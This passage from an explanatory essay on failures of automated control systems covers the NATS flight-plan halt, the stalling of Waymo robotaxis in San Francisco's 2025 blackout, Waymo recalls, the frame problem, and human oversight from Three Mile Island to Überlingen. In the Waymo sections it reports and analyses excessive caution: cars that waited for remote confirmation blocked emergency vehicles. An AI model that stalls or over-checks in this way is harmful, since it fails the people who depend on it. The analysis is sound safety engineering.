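NATS also told the panel that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many were, so continuing to process the others might have spread the damage. Halting raised an alarm and left the decision to an engineer. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the system must not lose any plan, because later messages often amend earlier ones, and an amendment to a missing plan can also go wrong.

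The panel disagreed and concluded, after long discussions, that the design should have allowed the faulty plan to be isolated. That seems right, because the software could have tested whether the problem was limited to one plan. It could have set the plan aside, alerted staff and tried the next one. If that also failed, the data might be corrupt and the system should halt. If the next 50 plans all produced sensible routes, the fault was almost certainly in the one plan, which a person could enter by hand. At 800 plans an hour, the test would take less than four minutes. Processed plans normally reach the controllers' system four hours before anyone needs them, so the software could have held back all 50 until the test was over.

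Frequentis Comsoft conceded part of the point, agreeing with hindsight that its design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already halted the main system.

#### Getting out of the safe state

The four-hour store of plans also explains why the halt was safe for aircraft already in the air, which cannot stop and wait as a train can. Controllers still had the data for those flights, and staff concentrated on updating it by hand. NATS told the CAA's panel that staff can keep up for about two hours before NATS has to restrict flights. A half-hour halt would therefore have caused little disruption.

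This one lasted much longer because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, and the software removed a plan only after processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the equipment, the queue sent the same plan and the system halted again.

The engineers asked for help in a fixed order. The first specialist, who was on call at home because of a public holiday, tried what was possible remotely and then took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. A more senior engineer joined more than three hours after the failure and could not interpret the error message. Nobody contacted the manufacturer for more than four hours. Its engineers estimate that they then found the solution within 30 minutes.

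NATS could also have employed enough staff to do the software's work by hand. It calculated that handling 80% of the normal workload this way would take about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, and that they would make more mistakes than the software. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified, though it wanted NATS to match its on-site engineering staffing more closely to the volume of air traffic.

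### San Francisco, December 2025: cars waiting at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

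Cars sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that they could go, and waited at the junction for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports no notable difficulty with dark signals during the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

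Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (It also speaks of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.)

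*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the harm. A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, which would have disrupted traffic anyway.

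Early explanations differed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage had also knocked out mobile phone networks, so the cars might have lost contact with their remote staff. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised both that possibility and the possibility that the staff had received more requests than they could handle. Waymo's later account supports the second explanation. The company has kept the times and places of individual stops confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much of the trouble the backlog of requests caused. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

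### The arithmetic of asking for help

Suppose cars send 80 requests a minute after a power cut, and remote staff can answer 50. The queue grows by 30 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 300 ÷ 50 = 6 minutes. After twenty minutes, the wait is 12 minutes. More generally, if *a* requests arrive each minute and staff answer *c*, a car that joins after *t* minutes waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c* minutes. While *a* is below *c*, there is hardly any queue, so the service seems to work well until shortly before it breaks down.

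A real fleet has a limited number of cars, and a waiting car sends no new requests. If the 80 requests a minute came from 800 cars that each drove for ten minutes between requests, the queue would grow more slowly and level off with 300 cars, three-eighths of the fleet, standing still. The 500 cars still driving would then send 50 requests a minute, which the staff could just manage.

This level of staffing would have looked generous the day before the power cut. If each of the 800 cars normally drives for 100 minutes between requests, together they send about 8 requests a minute, less than a sixth of what the staff can answer. These requests come at different times because they have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van or an unfamiliar roadworks sign. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to ask for help at once. Britain's railway had this problem on a smaller scale in 2019,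 when 22 trains each needed a technician with a laptop.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo would not say at the hearing how that number compared with the size of its fleet. Hiring more assistants would help, but a team large enough for the worst evening of the year would have little to do on other evenings.

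The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If they answer requests as they arrive, a car on a quiet side street gets the same priority as one in front of an ambulance. Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He warned that a badly managed queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since set up a form of triage.

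#### When caution stops being worth it

Stopping to ask for help can be right when the wait is short but wrong when it is long. Suppose an automated car asks for help at a junction, where crossing without a reply has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 million crash. The expected loss from crossing is $10. Waiting delays the car and ten vehicles behind it, and each vehicle's time is worth $20 an hour. A ten-second wait therefore costs about 60 cents, so asking is worthwhile. A six-minute wait costs $22, so the car should go. These figures exclude any harm from delaying an ambulance.

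A car cannot make that comparison without an estimate of the wait. The cars were therefore also missing the length of the queue, which Waymo's central system could have supplied. A car that received an estimate of six minutes could take its turn at the junction if the way was clear, or choose a route with fewer dark signals.

The calculation also shows why Waymo's precaution made sense when the company introduced it. With a small fleet, replies came quickly and requests caused almost no delay. As the fleet grew, the rule for each car stayed the same, but more cars could send requests at the same time. The rule's design therefore depended partly on the size of the fleet.

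Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition without a person, while a level 3 car still relies on a human to take over. By his reading, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, and waits for remote help, arguably does not belong in level 4, and he would place it in level 3.

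### Telling every car at once

Most of the requests that evening must have raised nearly the same question, whether a dark signal was out of order and the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop. Answering each car separately means supplying the same fact hundreds of times. Waymo's main remedy is to let staff mark a region as blacked out. The cars there now receive that information and ask for fewer confirmations. In the queue example, removing 30 of the 80 requests would be enough to stop the queue from growing.

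Somebody still has to notice the outage, so Waymo has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. A single request reveals little about the cause, but a hundred in a few minutes strongly suggest that the cars have met the same problem. The same method could detect a faulty map update or a closed bridge if the alert also covered requests that are not about traffic lights.

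The remedy does not cover everything that happens in a power cut. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions in December, and a car that detects only that the lights are out may apply the four-way rule where an officer is giving different instructions. The remedy also does not cover other surprises, such as flat batteries and floods. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. Remote staff cannot move a car with a flat battery by replying to it. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city again on 18 November, after a storm left several cars unable to get through flooded streets.

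San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. SFMTA is concerned about earthquakes, when gas leaks may start fires and people may need to evacuate along streets where the cars have stopped. An earthquake could also bring down the phone network, leaving the cars unable to contact anyone for help.

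## Human instructions and exceptions to rules

An automated car can treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop unless a police officer is directing traffic there. The car's cameras can record the officer's gesture, but the car also has to respond to what the gesture means and to the officer's authority to override the normal rules, which a passer-by usually doesn't have. Traffic cones and the flashing lights of a school bus are also easy to detect, but the right response depends on why someone placed the cones or turned on the lights.

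Waymo's robotaxis have made mistakes with all of these, so the company has issued several recalls. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, so the cars often stay in service.

### An officer hidden from view

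One of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car probably stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer and set off again too soon.

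A human driver who sees an officer's raised hand at a green light has to understand that the officer is directing traffic, that the signal is meant for their car, and that it overrides the light. The order stays in force even if a bus then passes in front of the officer, because it lasts until the officer withdraws it or stops directing traffic. It also helps to realise that the officer has probably stopped the driver's lane to let another one move.

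While the officer was hidden, the car's current readings may have looked like those from a junction with no officer. As with the train that disappeared from detection near Fort Totten, the missing fact was in the earlier readings, so the car needed to keep the officer's order in memory.

It is harder to decide how long the car should keep following the order. If it waits for a signal to go, it will be stuck when the officer walks away unseen. If the order expires after ten seconds, the car will move off too early whenever a lorry blocks its view for longer than that. A human driver would look for other evidence, such as whether the cross traffic is still moving. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan also asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

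Waymo finished updating its cars for this defect on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Its other November recall, for driving in closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had already recalled cars for a similar problem in June. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, Waymo attributes the incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

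These causes need different remedies. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone needs to interpret signs and cones better or receive a list of closures in advance. A car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something less dangerous has a badly chosen objective rather than missing context. Waymo's update dealt with both problems and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. This gives workers some protection even when the software has not established that workers are present.

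The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. (Rivers dates this to 9 November, while Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November.)

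According to Rivers, another Waymo car came up behind a traffic break the following day. In a traffic break, police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights flashing, so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with a crash. The Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to overtake, and the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", saying that the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The DMV noted that earlier incidents on 18 May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and that the new incidents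 happened after these. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Hogan doubts that the car at the traffic break would have done much damage, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles. But he points out that police and construction workers may treat a road as closed while a robotaxi is still driving on it. Somebody who steps into a closed lane to pick up debris may not look for traffic first.

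### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm swings out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had caused no such problem until a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting beside a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the road.

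Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible rules. They conflict when the bus has its stop arm out, and stopping must then take priority. To address this, Waymo added the priority to its software between 5 and 17 November 2025.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the behaviour. School districts counted more incidents, 20 in Austin and at least 6 in Atlanta, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. The counts do not necessarily conflict, because not every incident leads to a citation. None of the incidents Waymo linked to this defect involved a collision. However, GovTech quotes a letter in which the Austin district described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road.

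On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The problem therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for about two months before that date, and nearly twelve months passed between the update and the inquiry. At a constant rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the update. If, for example, only 60 out of 100 did, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about 5. NHTSA would also have to allow for growth in the fleet.

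The software must also recognise when a bus is preparing to load passengers. In an earlier request for information, NHTSA counted passing a bus at this stage as improper, for example when the stop arm was beginning to extend.

Some situations near schools call for caution even when no signal requires it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB says the car was travelling at 17 miles an hour when the child ran out between stopped vehicles. Waymo reported minor injuries. A driver who recognised the morning drop-off might have slowed down before any child stepped into the road, although 17 miles an hour is fairly slow. NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened investigations.

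### How many vehicles the recalls cover

Reports of the November recalls give different numbers. According to Rivers, each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Both recalls cover the same cars, so adding the two figures would count each car twice. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number at 3,871, but that is the figure for the June recall. The June figure is also easy to confuse with the 3,791 cars that Waymo recalled in May because they might enter flooded roads, as described in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

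| Recall or inquiry | Behaviour | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 recall | Driving on while a school bus is stopped | 3,067 |
| May 2026 recall | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 recall | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 inquiry | Passing school buses after the December recall | 2,895 |
| November 2026 recall | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
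| November 2026 recall | Failing to stay stopped for a person directing traffic | 4,488 |

The numbers differ partly because the fleet grew and partly because the filings cover different cars. The June recall, for instance, covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also covered the sixth.

### The argument that rules cannot list their exceptions

Waymo corrected several of these mistakes by changing its software to handle more exceptions. Artificial intelligence researchers argued decades ago that such a list of exceptions can never be complete.

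In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, in which they tried to express in formal logic what a machine would need in order to plan ordinary actions. In one example, to prove that a person could look up a phone number and then call it, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book. The need to state what each action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem. With *n* possible actions and *m* facts about the world, a programmer might need *n* × *m* such statements, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts.

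McCarthy also described the qualification problem, which concerns the conditions an action needs to succeed. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of conditions is, somebody can always think of another.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the frame problem a broader meaning in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. He imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot has in its memory that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before moving. It is still proving trivial ones, such as that the wall will stay the same colour, when the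 bomb goes off. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits still, listing thousands of them to ignore, and the bomb explodes again.

Together, these problems suggest the following argument:

1. Any practical rule for action has exceptions.
2. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.
3. To recognise an unlisted exception, a controller would have to find the relevant facts among a vast number of irrelevant ones, and it cannot examine them all in time.
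4. A controller has only its rules to go on.
5. Therefore, a controller will meet situations in which its rules lead to the wrong action.

This is a strong argument against controllers that follow written rules. Logicians have since reduced the original frame problem by letting a program assume that a fact stays true unless something changes it. McCarthy proposed a similar default for the qualification problem, letting a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless it has information that something does. The first default would help a car when the officer is hidden from view, because the officer's order would stay in force. But somebody still has to specify what cancels the order, and those conditions have exceptions too.

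### Testing the premises on systems that learn

Many modern controllers learn part of their behaviour from examples, and this weakens some of the premises more than others.

The first premise is true of rules short enough for a person to write. A learned policy is also a rule *f*, but it can have millions of adjustable numbers and be far too complicated to write by hand, so it can contain exceptions that nobody has put into words. A system trained on enough recordings of junctions might learn that an officer's raised hand overrides a green light, even if no programmer wrote that exception.

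Nobody has to list the exceptions for a trained system, but its training data has to include them or something similar enough. Suppose a company has 10,000 recordings of people directing traffic and sorts them into types, 200 of which occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a chance of about 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%, that the next encounter will be of a new type. A fleet that meets 500 people directing traffic each day would then have about ten encounters of new types. The system may handle most of these correctly because they resemble familiar ones, but its makers cannot check this for cases they have never seen.

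Learning largely removes the time problem in the third premise. A neural network usually performs a fixed amount of calculation on each set of readings, so it does not get stuck as Dennett's second robot does. But it can still leave out a relevant fact, as the first robot did, and may show no sign of trouble. From outside, this can look like the case of the car that lost sight of the officer, which probably moved off when it should have waited, rather than hesitating for too long.

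A version of the frame problem also remains for the engineers. When they change one part of a system, they need to establish which of its behaviours will stay the same. Waymo changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour and left the feature about priority vehicles in place. The combination produced a new behaviour beside school buses. Testing can catch such effects, but only in situations that somebody thinks to test. (The recall filings do not separate learned parts of the software from written rules, so the incidents cannot show which kind is more prone to this.)

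The fourth premise is the weakest for learned systems, because their training data can come from far outside the task. Human drivers also benefit from knowledge gained outside the task, since they learn what police officers do long before they learn to drive. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California. He was confused, but he saw a police car swerving ahead with its lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind it.

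That response also suggests a written rule that needs no list of exceptions, which is to slow down and stay behind any emergency vehicle that is behaving unusually. This rule would have been enough at the traffic break, but it would not work everywhere because caution can also cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stalled during San Francisco's power cut.

The argument therefore shows only that a machine's makers cannot be sure they have covered every exception, not that the machine will always handle exceptions badly. People make mistakes with exceptions too, and before it decided on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. How much the remaining mistakes matter depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do.

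### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary city streets. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. It compared the cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash studied.

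In the group's earlier paper, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers.

More recent claims come from Waymo itself. In a statement about the school-bus recall, published by The Robot Report, its chief safety officer said that Waymo's vehicles had injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth the rate of human drivers. Rivers mentions a later company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

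The two papers' authors work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, though the crash reports are public because NHTSA requires them. The human rate is partly an estimate, since people do not report every injury crash to the police. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison of fatal crashes. These weaknesses could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but probably not enough to eliminate the large difference in injury crashes.

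For the incidents behind the 2026 recalls, the study's more important limits are that it covered only city streets and counted only crashes. It therefore provides no evidence about closed freeway lanes, and a car that passes a school bus while a child is in the road does not affect the crash rate unless it hits somebody.

### Safer on average and worse in unusual situations

A driver's average crash rate depends on the crash rate in each kind of situation and how common each kind is. If the driver covers a share *q* of all miles in unusual situations, the average is (1 − *q*) × *r*₁ + *q* × *r*₂, where *r*₁ is the crash rate in ordinary situations and *r*₂ is the rate in unusual ones.

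Suppose one mile in 1,000 involves an unusual situation, and human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary and unusual situations alike. Suppose also that an automated car has 0.6 in ordinary situations but 70 in unusual ones, which is 25 times the human rate. Its average is 0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 70 ≈ 0.67, still 76% below the human average. The two averages would be equal only if the automated car's rate in unusual situations reached about 2,200, nearly 800 times the human rate.

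This pattern is plausible because people and automated cars tend to fail for different reasons. People cause many crashes by driving drunk, tired, distracted or too fast. Software can avoid these causes on every trip, which prevents many ordinary crashes. But avoiding them does not help a car interpret an officer's gesture, which most people find easy because they already know what officers do.

The average also does not show who bears the remaining risk. Passengers and other road users may be much safer overall while construction workers in closed lanes are in more danger than before. Because the cars share software, they can make the same mistake together, as seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May.

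Measuring performance in these situations requires counting how often the cars encounter them. Eight closed-lane incidents in about five weeks might be one in every ten closures the cars encountered or one in every ten thousand. If regulators knew the number of closures, they could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes. Similarly, for school buses, the useful figure is the number of illegal passes per stopped bus, not per mile.

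## Whether a human would have decided better

When an automatic system causes an accident, people often assume that a person in its place would have prevented it. A gatekeeper would have seen the anglers on the gravel bar and kept the gate shut. For any particular accident, this assumption depends on four premises:

1. A person would have had the fact that the controller was missing.
2. The person would have understood what it meant.
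3. There would have been time to act on it.
4. The person would have had the power to act.

A human prevents the accident only if all four conditions hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so someone who seems well placed at every step would still fail more often than not.

In several of the accidents already described, a person was involved and one of the premises failed.

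| Accident | Person who might have helped | What the person lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Remote operator of the pumps | The fact, because the screen showed the same false water level that the controller used |
| Moerdijk, 2014 | Plant operators | Understanding, because they had no training in starting up the plant |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | Cruise's remote staff | Time, because the car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping |
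| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Staff at the monitoring centre | Power, because they could not operate the valves |

These cases are a biased sample. When an operator notices a problem and fixes it, there is usually no accident or public inquiry, so successes are much harder to count. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own procedures and automatic systems would work without it.

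### Having the fact

The first premise is strongest for people on site, such as the technician in Lawrence who heard the gas. It is weaker for remote operators, including those who carried out the Texas power cuts in 2021, because they have only the readings and records that reach the control room.

### Understanding it

A person who supervises an automatic process may understand it less well than someone who runs it by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators with the tasks the designers could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

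Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

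The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over at once has very little information to act on. The automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate.

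Bainbridge, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or training them on simulators. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She based her argument on other people's studies and reported few measurements of her own, but later experiments have tested parts of it.

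#### Experiments on people who supervise

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and corrected most faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. They caught 82% of them when the routine's reliability varied from one period to the next, but only 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults. The volunteers in the first experiment therefore seem to have missed faults because of how they divided their attention, not because they were unable to see them.

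Endsley and Esin Kiris ran a related experiment in 1995. Volunteers chose driving routes with help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had let the computer make all the decisions took longer to decide for themselves after it failed. They had perceived the facts (Endsley's first level of situation awareness) about as well as the others but understood them less well (the second level).

People supervising an automated system can also fail to avoid a danger they are looking at. In experiments published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for about half an hour before the car approached an obstacle that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Some apparently expected the car to deal with it.

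More recent evidence on fading skills comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the fall.

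#### Automation bias

People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions and neglect evidence against them. Psychologists call this automation bias. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong suggestion.

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually right. On events the aid missed, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

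Professionals make these errors too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

None of these people were running infrastructure, and the researchers planted many more errors than a good controller makes, so the percentages do not transfer to a control room. But rarer errors would probably be harder to catch, because people would have even less reason to expect them.

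### Three Mile Island: operators overruled a correct response

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident and reported that October.

The trouble began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

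About two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered the emergency pumps. About two and a half minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. The level was high and rising, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They had no instrument that directly measured the water in the reactor.

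At Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressuriser was no longer a reliable proxy for the amount of water in the reactor. The valve at the top of the pressuriser was open, so water and steam moved up into it while the reactor was losing water. The automatic rule did not depend on that level. It started the emergency cooling pumps when pressure was low, which was the right response to a leak whether or not anybody knew where the leak was. The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps running.

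The first two premises both failed. The operators had false information about the valve, and their training led them to misread the water level. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but nobody adequately warned Three Mile Island.

A person also stopped the leak. A supervisor who had recently arrived in the control room suspected the valve, and the operators closed a second valve behind it. No automatic system would have done that. Someone new to the problem has no earlier diagnosis to defend, so they may be more useful than another person who has been watching the same screens all night.

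### Time and the power to act

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) similarly reserve fully automatic operation for routine tasks and for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds.

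Even a minute may not be enough for a person to respond, as Spain's operators found when they had to switch equipment by hand during the 2025 blackout. The number of simultaneous decisions also matters, since Waymo's remote staff could help one car quickly but not hundreds at once. Designers can sometimes give people more time, for example by making a dam gate open in steps.

To have the power to act, a supervisor needs both working controls and permission to use them. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a supervisor who can interrupt an automatic system from one who must approve its actions beforehand, and they recommend the second arrangement for decisions with serious consequences. Requiring approval helps little if the supervisor has no practical way to refuse, for instance because requests arrive too fast to read or a manager will object to every delay.

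The European Union's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk AI systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. These systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A recent amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

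Without that authority, a supervisor may serve mainly as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, comparing the supervisor to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the misleading valve light.

### Überlingen: two sets of instructions

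On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had a collision-avoidance device called TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their devices exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet.

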